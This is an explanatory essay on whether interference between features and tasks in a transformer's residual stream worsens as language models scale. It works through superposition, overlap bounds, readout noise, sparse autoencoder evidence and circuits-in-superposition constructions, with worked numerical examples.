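# Does interference between tasks in the transformer's residual stream hurt performance as models grow?

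## The residual stream and the claim about interference

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to lower the loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Loss falls fairly smoothly as the parameter count rises, which is one reason developers have built larger and larger models.

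A transformer uses the same parameters for a very large number of tasks, such as closing brackets in code, recalling capital cities, and tracking who is speaking in a dialogue. All of these tasks pass their intermediate results through one vector per token, the residual stream. On the usual account, this vector has fewer dimensions than the model has things to store in it, so unrelated tasks can disturb each other, which is called interference or cross-talk. If interference grew faster than the useful signal as models got bigger, adding parameters would eventually stop helping and might even hurt performance.

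### How a layer uses the stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is the width of the model. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads bring in information from the vectors of other tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then applies a nonlinear function to each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each takes a linear projection of it as input, which researchers call reading, and adds its result back in, which they call writing. Leaving attention aside, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the step at layer $\ell$ as

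$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma(h^{(\ell-1)}) + b_{fc}\right) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the vector, $W_{fc}$ projects it onto the MLP's neurons, $\sigma$ suppresses negative values, and $W_{\text{proj}}$ turns the neurons' activity back into a vector of width $m$. The $b$ terms are constants. The right-hand side includes the old vector $h^{(\ell-1)}$ unchanged, so whatever earlier layers added stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it.

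*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of this design. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The stream's value at any depth is the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added so far. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also found some neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, a hint that these neurons erase what earlier layers wrote. In *MUDDFormer*, Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025) suspect that in very deep models the stream "may be overloaded" and become a bottleneck.

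Updates to the stream are additive, so people often call it linear. But *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a vector added at one layer does not simply travel upward unchanged. Every later layer rescales the stream and applies a nonlinear function to it, so the added vector also changes what those layers add. A small disturbance at layer 10 may have vanished or grown by layer 30.

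### Features and why they overlap

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the sentence mentions a dog". The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes features, which are hypotheses about the variables the model uses, from components such as neurons and attention heads, where computation happens.

The usual hypothesis is that each feature has a direction in the stream. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and value $f_i$ on the current token, the stream is roughly the sum of all the $f_i w_i$. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the angles between feature directions matter rather than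 the stream's individual coordinates.

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, two in a plane and three in a room. If a model represents more than $m$ features as directions in that space, some of the directions have to overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this arrangement superposition and treat interference as its drawback. The interference can be small because features are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero on any given token. Only the features that are nonzero on the same token produce interference, and their number, $k$, may be a tiny fraction of all the features the model has.

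In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, which also requires that a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. If features overlap and can't be recovered, information has just been lost. Their smallest example stores two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0), and the network stores only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads positive values as feature 1 and negative values as feature 2 fails only when both are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$ that is one input in 10,000, and the decoder accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. The best purely linear decoder accounts for half, however rare the features are. The same overlap can therefore be nearly harmless or quite damaging, depending on how the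 network decodes it.

### The readout equation

To use feature $i$, a later layer takes the dot product of the stream $h$ with some readout direction $v_i$. Shi and colleagues split the result into a signal, a cross-talk term and a residual, which appear here in that order:

$$h\cdot v_i \;=\; f_i\,(w_i\cdot v_i) \;+\; \sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,(w_j\cdot v_i) \;+\; \xi\cdot v_i$$

The signal is the wanted feature's value times the overlap between that feature's direction and the readout. The cross-talk is the sum of the same product over all the other features. The residual term comes from $\xi$, the part of the stream that the listed features don't account for.

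Suppose the readout matches the feature's direction exactly and the feature has value 1. Two unrelated features are also active with value 1, and their overlaps with the readout are 0.2 and −0.1. The layer then gets 1.1 instead of 1. The two errors partly cancel, as errors of random sign tend to do, and the thousands of inactive features contribute nothing.

Over many inputs, the natural summary is the signal-to-interference ratio, the variance of the wanted feature in the readout divided by the variance that all the others contribute. For uncorrelated features it is

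$$\text{SIR}_i = \frac{(w_i\cdot v_i)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}{\sum_{j\neq i}(w_j\cdot v_i)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f_j)}$$

The readout direction $v_i$ can differ from the feature's stored direction $w_i$. Training can tilt $v_i$ away from the features that would interfere most, and a nonlinear function applied afterwards can set small values to zero. Measuring the overlap between the stored directions $w_i$ and $w_j$ is therefore not enough to determine how much interference remains.

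### Three places where tasks can disturb each other

The readout equation describes activations on a single forward pass, which is one run of the model over some text. Two tasks interfere in that pass only if their features are active on the same token, and the interference ends when one task's features are no longer active. For example, a model that answers a chemistry question well might answer it slightly worse if it must also answer in rhyme.

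Shared weights are a more permanent source of interference. If features overlap both before and after a weight matrix, the effective connections between them overlap too. The simplest network in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, and its task is to copy each feature to itself. It has 2,000 weights (plus some constants) but 10,000 effective feature-to-feature connections, and the task needs only the 100 that link a feature to itself. The useless connections, which the paper calls interference weights, are essentially noise that raises the loss or at least does not lower it.

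Tasks can also interfere during training. Each training step computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so that loss falls on the current batch of text. A step that helps one task can undo what the model had learned for another. In a synthetic mixture of tasks, *Why Larger Models Learn More* finds that smaller models use their neurons for the frequent or simple tasks. A task that loses out to this gradient interference is usually missing from the finished model rather than performed noisily. Measuring only activations can therefore be misleading, since a small model may show little cross-talk simply because it never learned the rare tasks. The competition in this experiment is worse in small models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if interference hurt performance more as models grow.

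### The claim in its strongest form

The pessimistic argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A model with more parameters learns more tasks.
2. The number of pairs of tasks grows faster than the number of tasks. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950, and 1,000 make 499,500.
3. Each pair is an opportunity for interference, and the typical interference per pair does not shrink fast enough to make up for the growing number of pairs.

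Therefore interference eventually outgrows the useful signal, and performance suffers as models grow.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 3, which is easy to overlook because the arithmetic of premise 2 is so striking. The number of pairs also exaggerates the problem for any one task. Each of $N$ tasks can be disturbed by only $N-1$ others, so the interference in a single readout grows at most in proportion to $N$, not $N^2$. Only features active on the same token interfere, and a model that knows ten times as many tasks does not perform ten times as many on each token. A wider stream also has room for smaller overlaps. However, a few overlaps between features that often occur together could do more damage than thousands of others.

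*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) is the most obvious candidate for a source of this claim, but it makes a different argument. It starts from measured scaling exponents, the powers with which loss falls as resources grow. With an exponent of 0.1, which Coveney and Succi consider generous, cutting the error tenfold takes ten billion times the resources. They attribute such low exponents to heavy-tailed random fluctuations inside the models and to spurious correlations, which multiply as a data set grows, regardless of its content. The point about spurious correlations resembles counting pairs, but it concerns data rather than tasks. They formally define a wall as a change in the exponent's sign, so that more resources would make accuracy worse, and they say the exponents are still positive.

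Research on human multitasking is more closely related to the claim. Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues (2014), in *Multitasking versus multiplexing*, asked why people can type out a written text while repeating speech they hear, yet struggle to read aloud while taking dictation. Their answer is that the second pair of tasks uses the same internal representations. In their models, even modest sharing sharply cut the number of tasks worth doing at once, and the size of the system made almost no difference. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) reaches a similar result for simple networks, assuming that interference is symmetric and all-or-none. The theoretical maximum number of simultaneous tasks rises with network size, but the expected number reaches a limit. Both results concern tasks carried out at the same moment. They support the claim that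 growth does not eliminate interference, which is weaker than the claim that growth makes it worse.

*Understanding Inverse Scaling and Emergence in Multitask Representation Learning* proposes that competition between tasks could explain why accuracy on certain tasks drops as a model grows. But it analyses linear representations, and it concerns particular tasks rather than overall performance. Olah and colleagues come closest to premise 2, since in their account the number of possible connections is the square of the number of features. They raise this mainly as an obstacle to analysing models and don't use it to predict performance.

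None of these works makes the full argument. It is a hypothesis that combines credible claims from them, and it is worth testing.

### Width and parameter count

The claim is about parameters, but room in the stream depends on width, and parameter count does not grow in proportion to width. A standard layer of width $m$ has four $m \times m$ matrices in attention and two $m \times 4m$ matrices in the MLP, which makes $12m^2$ parameters per layer and about $12Lm^2$ for $L$ layers. The MLP has two thirds of these parameters, which agrees with the figure Gurnee and colleagues give.

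Two of the models that Xiao and colleagues trained are nearly the same size, but one has a residual stream a third wider than the other. The wider model has 24 layers and a width of 2,048, and the narrower one has 42 layers and a width of 1,536. The formula gives 1.21 billion and 1.19 billion parameters. The reported totals are higher, at 1.4 and 1.34 billion, mostly because they include the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

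At fixed depth, the residual stream's width grows as the square root of the parameter count. If depth grows in proportion to width, width grows only as the cube root. A hundredfold increase in parameters then widens the stream by a factor of 10 in the first case and about 4.6 in the second. If the number of features also grew a hundredfold, each dimension would have to carry 10 to 22 times as many. This is probably the best version of the pessimistic argument, because width does grow more slowly than the parameter count. But it still depends on features multiplying as fast as parameters and on the extra crowding hurting performance.

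Scaling laws do not help much here because they usually include parameter count but not width. Katta (2024) uses such a law to argue that two common assumptions contradict each other. The first is that sparse features in superposition across a layer fully explain how networks represent features. The second is that equally good models trained on the same data learn identical features. If the first assumption is false, features per dimension would be an incomplete measure of what a model represents.

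A network can also gain neurons without gaining nonzero parameters. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) tests this and finds less interference and better performance in networks where interference was the limiting factor. A "bigger" model can therefore have more width, more depth or more neurons, and we can learn little about interference from comparing two models unless we know which of these differs.

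### Four questions

The hypothesis bundles together several things that could be true or false independently. It helps to ask:

1. Does interference between unrelated features exist in trained language models?
2. Does it raise the loss?
3. Does it grow in absolute terms as models get larger?
4. Does it grow relative to the signal?

The existence of interference is the easiest part of the claim to establish. *Signal in the Noise* identifies pairs of features with unrelated meanings that interfere in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, and uses such pairs to shift the models' predictions. Because these shifts came from deliberate intervention, they don't show how much the same interference hurts performance on ordinary text.

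Whether interference hurts performance is harder to determine. Gurnee and colleagues describe interference as loss-increasing, and Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that superposition is a key contributor to the loss and a cause of its steady fall with model size. But a network of the same width without interference would have to drop features, which could raise the loss more than interference does. In the one-dimensional example of Shi and colleagues, storing both features gives a total error of $2p^2$, while keeping one and discarding the other gives $p$, so storing both is better whenever $p$ is below one half. Sharing dimensions can therefore be the best use of the available width, even if the resulting interference raises the loss above that of an ideal, much wider network.

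Absolute growth in interference is weak evidence for the pessimistic claim, which depends on the ratio of signal to interference. If cross-talk in a readout doubled while the signal tripled, the readout would be cleaner than before. The ratio may also change differently for different features. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies a signal-to-interference ratio to single neurons and proposes a model in which the budget for isolating features grows in proportion to the number of neurons. In this model, the budget goes first to the most important features, and the rest remain mixed. The average ratio over all features could then get worse simply because a larger model represents many additional rare, poorly separated features, even if everything the smaller model could do became more reliable.

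## How much interference a stream of a given width must carry

The interference in a residual stream depends on its width $m$, the number of stored features $d$, and the number $k$ that are active on the same token. It depends far more on $k$ than on $d$, although the pessimistic argument relies on growth in $d$.

### Three directions in a plane

Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in a two-dimensional stream. The feature directions are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac12$. Feature values are zero or positive. Each readout takes the dot product of the stream with its feature's direction, then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

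Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The three dot products are 1, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct feature values. The same holds for any other positive value, so two dimensions can hold three features without error as long as only one is active at a time.

With features 1 and 2 both active at value 1, each reads as $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$ and the third as $-1$. After the ReLU, the correct two features are on, at half their true strength. With all three active at value 1, the directions cancel and the stream is the zero vector, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active.

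### The least possible overlap

A better arrangement can reduce the overlap only so far. For any $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $d>m$, Shi and colleagues give the classical bound

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\;\ge\;\frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

The proof uses the $d\times d$ matrix of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero because the directions lie in $m$ dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the $m$ eigenvalues are equal, at $d/m$ each, giving $d^2/m$. Subtracting the $d$ ones on the diagonal leaves the bound, $d(d-m)/m$. For the three directions in a plane the bound is 1.5, and the six ordered pairs contribute $\tfrac14$ each, for a total of 1.5, so that arrangement is the best possible.

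Dividing the bound by the number of ordered pairs, $d(d-1)$, gives a minimum for the average squared overlap. The worst pair must be at least as bad as the average, which gives the Welch bound:

$$\max_{i\neq j}|w_i\cdot w_j|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

When features far outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to $1/\sqrt m$ and barely depends on the number of features, $d$. It is 0.036 at width 768 (GPT-2-Small) and 0.011 at width 8,192, which is typical of models with about 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues note that at most $m(m+1)/2$ directions can attain the bound, or about 295,000 and 33.6 million at these widths. With more directions, the worst overlaps grow slowly. A typical direction overlaps with its nearest neighbor by about 0.16 among 100,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, and by about 0.08 among ten trillion in 8,192 dimensions.

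The total overlap grows roughly as $d^2$, like the number of pairs in the pessimistic argument. But one feature's share averages only $(d-m)/m$, and most of that share comes from features that are inactive on any given token.

### Only active features make noise

Suppose $k$ other features are active, each with value 1 and a random direction. Rotate the axes so that the readout direction becomes the first axis. The overlap between a random direction and the readout is then simply that direction's first coordinate. The squares of its $m$ coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/m$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the overlap has mean zero and variance $1/m$. The variances of independent terms add up:

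$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{interference})\approx\frac{k}{m}$$

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives the same expression as an upper limit for features with values between −1 and 1.

With 50 other active features, the variance is 0.065 at width 768 and 0.006 at width 8,192. The typical error in a readout is the square root of the variance, or about 0.26 and 0.08 at the two widths, against a signal of 1. The wider stream is as noisy with about 533 other active features as the narrower one is with 50.

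These errors matter a great deal when a layer's computation depends on whether a feature is on. Suppose a feature counts as on when its readout is above 0.5. At width 768, an absent feature exceeds that threshold by chance about 2.5% of the time, so a model with a million features would have about 25,000 false positives on every token. At width 8,192, the chance is below one in ten billion per feature.

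The total number of features comes in here, because each absent feature is another opportunity for a false alarm. But the probability of a large error falls so steeply that a little extra width makes up for a lot of extra features. In the notation used here, Vompa's sufficient condition for keeping every readout's interference below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

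With $k=50$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, a million features require a width of about 7,650, and a billion require about 10,400. Increasing the number of features a thousandfold requires 36% more width, while doubling $k$ doubles the required width. Vompa ran 40,000 simulated trials for each of many combinations of width, feature count and $k$. A slightly sharper version of the formula came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

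There is a catch. The figure $k/m$ compares the noise with a feature that is on, whereas the signal-to-interference ratio uses the feature's variance over all tokens. A feature that is on for a fraction $k/d$ of tokens has a variance of only about $k/d$, so the ratio is

$$\frac{k/d}{k/m}=\frac{m}{d}$$

and the total number of features matters directly again. Most of what a purely linear readout reports about a rare feature is noise from tokens where that feature is absent. A better choice of readout directions helps only partly. For uncorrelated features of equal variance $\sigma^2$, Shi and colleagues show that reading each feature along its own direction gives a total squared error of at least $\sigma^2 d(d-m)/m$. The best linear readout can lower this to $\sigma^2(d-m)$, which still leaves a fraction $1-m/d$ of the features' variance unexplained. For two features in one dimension that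 is one half, the limit on linear decoders in their one-dimensional example.

A threshold removes most of this noise, because absent features usually give small readouts. So the claim that only the logarithm of $d$ matters holds for readouts followed by a suitable threshold, which an MLP can apply.

The other large assumption is that directions are random. Trained models can arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less with each other, or even help each other. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because one is evidence for the other. This helps on ordinary text but interferes with "Christmas in July". The random case is a useful reference point, but a trained model could do better or worse than it.

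### One linear map or a search

The $k/m$ result describes a typical set of active features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies a stricter requirement, that each feature have one fixed linear readout that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the right value for every possible combination of up to $k$ active features.

In the worst case, all the overlaps have the same sign and nothing cancels. If no overlap exceeds $\mu$, the cross-talk can reach $k\mu$, so keeping it below $\varepsilon$ requires $\mu\le\varepsilon/k$. Random directions achieve this at a width of about $(\log d)/\mu^2 = k^2(\log d)/\varepsilon^2$, so for a fixed $\varepsilon$, a width proportional to $k^2\log d$ is enough.

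Garg and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound on the width. In a stream much narrower than $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac dk$, at least one feature's readout overlaps by more than $\varepsilon/k$ with $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, and activating only $k$ features whose overlaps share that sign pushes the error above $\varepsilon$. This near-quadratic requirement holds even if the readout directions differ from the stored directions, although that freedom can help considerably. In one case Garg and colleagues construct, it lets linear readouts recover every feature even though all the stored directions are nearly parallel.

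Adding a constant and a ReLU doesn't either, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two readouts. If some input without the feature gives a higher reading than some input with it, no threshold can separate the inputs that have the feature from those that don't. In the three-direction example with one active feature, the linear readout already ranks the active feature above the others, and the ReLU only sets the negative values to zero.

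A decoder that searches for the feature values can work with much less width. Basis pursuit, a standard method from signal processing, picks the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed stream. With suitably chosen directions, it recovers every combination of $k$ features exactly at a width of about $k\log(d/k)$. This takes repeated computation rather than one matrix multiplication. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement a related iterative method, but the proof is no evidence that trained language models do so.

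The typical case is probably the better guide for a model that mostly processes ordinary combinations of features. The worst case matters more for unusual combinations and for inputs an attacker has designed.

### How fast active features would have to multiply

Interference gets worse with size only if $k$ grows faster than the width $m$. If $k$ grows at the same rate as $m$, $k/m$ stays constant, and if it grows more slowly, each readout has less interference, however many new features the model stores.

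To express this in parameters, we need to know how width grows. Liu and colleagues find that the parameter count $P$ rises as the 2.52 power of width in the Chinchilla models, a series that DeepMind trained to study scaling. Width therefore rises as about the 0.4 power of the parameter count, between the square root and cube root that follow from fixed depth and from depth proportional to width. The critical growth rate for $k$ depends on the readout:

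| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Width needed, ignoring logarithms | Interference worsens if $k$ outgrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Typical combinations | proportional to $k$ | $P^{0.4}$ |
| One linear map | Every combination | nearly proportional to $k^2$ | about $P^{0.2}$ |
| Sparse search | Every combination | proportional to $k$ | $P^{0.4}$ |

If a model with 50 active features per token grows a hundredfold in parameters, its width rises by a factor of 6.2. In the typical case, the larger model could then have about 310 active features per token before its readouts became noisier. If the number of stored features also rises a hundredfold, from one million to 100 million, the logarithm in Vompa's condition grows by 24%, and the limit drops to about 250. Under the worst-case requirement, the limit would be about 125, even before allowing for the logarithms.

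This arithmetic assumes that developers keep widening the stream. Liu and colleagues observe that from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters, models seem to have grown mainly in depth. If width stopped growing, any increase in $k$ would add interference. The pessimistic claim is therefore most plausible for very large models that grow mainly in depth.

### What is known about active features and model size

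Nobody has directly measured how $k$ grows. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, for the same middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researcher picks the dictionary's size, which leaves $d$ uncertain, but this uncertainty is tolerable because $d$ matters only logarithmically once there is a threshold.

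The uncertainty about $k$ is more serious, because researchers often set that too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that with $k$ held constant, larger language models need larger autoencoders to reach the same error. Either more active features per token or just more features in total could explain this. Trying several values of $k$ and keeping the one that looks best is also risky. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) warns that an autoencoder with the wrong number of active features learns incorrect features.

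Indirect evidence leans against rapid growth in the number of features active at once. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) finds that in larger Llama and Qwen models, a larger share of activations can be zero before performance suffers. If the active share falls as models get wider, the number of active neurons grows more slowly than the width, though it may still rise. The paper also finds that the effective rank of activations, roughly the number of dimensions they use, falls with model size in Gemma and Llama models. However, both findings are about activations rather than features, and one active neuron may serve several features or none.

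*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), which is harder to interpret, measures effective dimensionality with the participation ratio. This ratio is high when variance is spread evenly over many dimensions and low when a few dominate. Across eight base models on one set of prompts, it was about 3 to 7 in the part of the stream closest to the model's prediction and 33 to 65 in the large remainder. Neither ratio grew with width.

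This could be a sign that $k$ isn't growing much. It could also mean that the extra dimensions are going unused, but more likely a few high-variance directions dominate the participation ratio while many features share the thousands of lower-variance dimensions. If the extra dimensions were unused, $m$ in the formula $k/m$ would have to be the effective dimensionality rather than the nominal width. Then 50 active features in 65 dimensions would give an interference variance of 0.77, nearly as large as the signal, and few readouts would work. Either way, the result counts against treating real feature directions as uniformly random, because if they were, and the model used them about equally, the variance would be spread over almost the whole stream.

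### From noisy readouts to loss

These bounds all concern how accurately a decoder can recover feature values at one point in the network, but the model is trained to predict the next token. A layer does not need to recover every feature, and it couldn't, because it has only as many linear readouts as neurons, as Garg and colleagues point out. An error in a feature that has no bearing on the next token doesn't affect the loss, while a small error in an important feature may grow in later layers. So we can't turn a bound on readout error into a bound on the loss without knowing which features matter.

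Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, work out such an account for a simple network. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i=\frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

where the sum includes $i$ itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, and it falls as overlaps increase. Each of the three directions in a plane has capacity $\tfrac23$. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, $C_i$ is also the share of feature $i$'s variance that a linear readout along its own direction explains. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities of all features add up to at most $m$, so the width is a budget that the features have to share.

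Their network has fewer neurons than features and has to compute a weighted sum of the squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. At the optimum, very important features get a whole dimension each, unimportant ones get none, and those in between share dimensions. Sharing happens only if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variance comes from rare large values, is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, and sparse features have a kurtosis well above 3.

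Their formulas also show that interference can rise while loss falls. For three features with importances 10, 1 and 1 and a kurtosis of 11, the best network of width 1 stores only the most important feature, so there is no interference, and the loss is 20. At width 2, the two minor features share the new dimension. Their interference contributes 2.8 to the loss, but the total loss falls to 3.3.

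## How many computations can share one network

A network can store far more features than it can compute with. A stored feature needs only a direction, and it adds nothing to the stream on tokens where it is inactive. A computation also needs weights, which stay in place even when the current text doesn't use them. When a circuit (a group of neurons and weights that does one job) is idle, its weights still process any noise that reaches them as if it were real input, and from the second layer on, the results leak back into the circuits in use.

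### Every computation takes parameters

The logical AND of two features, which is 1 only if both are on, is one of the simplest things a layer can compute from them. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how wide a stream must be for neurons to compute it reliably for every possible pair. Each neuron adds the readouts of two features and compares the sum with a threshold. For a million features in random directions, with 50 active, their leading-order formulas give a width of about 9,300 for all 500 billion ANDs to be right at once on almost every input. Bringing the average number of wrong outputs close to zero takes a slightly larger width, about 9,800, because neurons that share a noisy readout fail together, so a few bad inputs can produce many errors.

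Neither width is much above 8,192, the width of a typical 70-billion-parameter model. But in this setup every AND has its own neuron, so the layer would need 500 billion neurons.

Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that sharing neurons can reduce the size of the network needed only so far. They consider a fixed architecture whose parameters determine which list of $N$ ANDs it computes, and in what order. The same $N$ outputs have $N!$ possible orders, and each order needs different parameters. The parameters must therefore hold at least $\log_2 N!$ bits, which is 18.5 million bits for a million outputs and grows roughly as $N\log_2 N$. A similar bound holds if the network may make some mistakes. With a fixed number of layers and bits per parameter, $n$ neurons per layer can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ outputs. By contrast, the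 number of features they can store grows exponentially with $n$ if the number of active features stays fixed.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit, makes no errors, and can pass its outputs to another network of the same kind. However, the basic version handles only a small, fixed number of active features. Handling $v$ active features multiplies the required network size by about $v\,2^v$, which is roughly 10,000 at $v=10$, and by a further logarithmic factor.

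Shi and colleagues point out that the limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in the family. One particular function can need a much smaller network. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that computes the ANDs of all pairs of $M$ features with a width of only about $\sqrt M$, ignoring logarithms. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. A later layer reads the AND of one pair by averaging the neurons that connect to both features. Other active features sometimes make the same neurons fire, but the average stays accurate as long as few features are active.

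This network always computes every pair, so its parameters don't have to specify which ones to compute. We can also infer little from the result about networks of realistic size. Even in an easier version, where the inputs don't overlap, the width bound contains a logarithmic factor that Shi and colleagues put at 25 billion for a million features.

Regularity probably helps real models too. A model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the capital of France is Paris can use some of the same neurons for both facts, because the answer is the same. The parameter limit matters most for tasks that have nothing in common, which are also the tasks the pessimistic argument is about.

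### Small networks inside a large one

In 2024, *Circuits in Superposition* extended this kind of analysis from single logic gates to whole circuits, each a small neural network. It concluded that the number of circuits that fit into a large network depends on their total parameter count rather than their neuron count. The calculation was right for one layer but wrong for several, because noise grows too much from layer to layer under the proposed arrangement. According to a correction notice from August 2025, which refers readers to a repaired construction, the main conclusion hardly changes.

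The repaired construction places $T$ circuits in one large MLP with $D$ neurons per layer. Each circuit is a small MLP with $d$ neurons per layer (in this section, $d$ is the width of a circuit, not the number of features). Together, the circuits have more neurons per layer than the large network ($Td>D$), but at most $z$ circuits are active on any input.

Each circuit neuron has copies in $S$ neurons of the large layer, and a readout averages them. Any two circuit neurons share at most one of these large-layer neurons. The large weight matrix is the sum of all the circuits' weights, each placed at the positions of that circuit's copies. The placement of copies changes from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

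Three kinds of error follow. The overlap error occurs when active circuits share neurons with another circuit. The copies of a circuit neuron occupy $S$ of $D/d$ available positions, so any two circuits have an average of $S^2d/D$ coincidences. Each shared neuron contributes $1/S$ of the other circuit's signal to the average, or $1/S^2$ after squaring. Multiplying this squared contribution by the average number of coincidences gives $d/D$, regardless of $S$. With $z$ active circuits, the typical error is about $\sqrt{zd/D}$. This is the same as the $k/m$ result for storage, with the $zd$ neurons of the active circuits as the active features.

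The propagation error appears at layer 2 and is the largest of the three. By then every idle circuit holds some overlap noise, with a mean square of $zd/D$, and its weights process that noise and send the result on to its own neurons. A ReLU blocks most of it. But if one of those neurons also belongs to an active circuit, the neuron is on and lets the noise through. Each idle circuit reaches a given active circuit with a mean squared strength of $d/D$, and there are nearly $T$ idle circuits, so

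$$\text{error}^2\;\approx\;T\cdot\frac{d}{D}\cdot\frac{zd}{D}\;=\;\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}$$

This error depends on the total number of circuits, $T$, because the weights of idle circuits stay active. The error also builds up in active circuits, reaching about $\sqrt{\ell-1}$ times its layer-2 value at layer $\ell$, but not in idle circuits, where the ReLUs keep clearing it.

The last error occurs when noise switches a neuron on or off at the wrong moment. It is negligible because the estimates above already assume that every neuron in an active circuit is on.

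All of this concerns the average error. For every circuit to work on every allowed input, the largest error has to be small as well. The logarithm of the number of possible combinations of active circuits is about $z\log T$, and the worst squared error exceeds the average one by roughly that factor. The number of circuits that fit is then

$$T\;\sim\;\frac{D^2}{z^2d^2}\quad\text{(ignoring logarithms)}$$

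### An example, and what growth does to it

Suppose 4,096 circuits, each 16 neurons wide, share a network with 4,096 neurons per layer, and four circuits are active at a time. The circuits have 65,536 neurons per layer in total, 16 times as many as the network. If the unknown constants are all 1, the overlap error at layer 1 is 0.125, compared with a signal of 1. The error in active circuits is 0.5 at layer 2 and reaches 1, as large as the signal, at layer 5.

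The worst-case limit on the number of circuits is much lower. If the logarithm stays in the formula, the worst error at layer 2 remains below the signal only up to about 630 circuits. With 4,096 circuits, no arrangement can give each circuit neuron more than four copies, so an idle circuit neuron that shared a large neuron with each of the four active circuits could receive an error of 1.

Doubling $D$ quadruples the number of parameters per layer. What happens to the error then depends on how $T$ and $z$ change.

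| Case | $D$ | $T$ | $z$ | Error at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Wider, same circuits | 8,192 | 4,096 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Wider, circuits grow with parameters | 8,192 | 16,384 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Same, with twice as many active | 8,192 | 16,384 | 8 | 0.71 |
| Same, with four times as many active | 8,192 | 16,384 | 16 | 1.0 |

In the formula, $Td^2$ is the number of weights that all the circuits need in one layer, and $D^2$ is the number the large network has. The squared error is the ratio of the two, multiplied by the number of active circuits, $z$. If the number of circuits grows in proportion to parameters and $z$ stays fixed, noise relative to signal stays constant.

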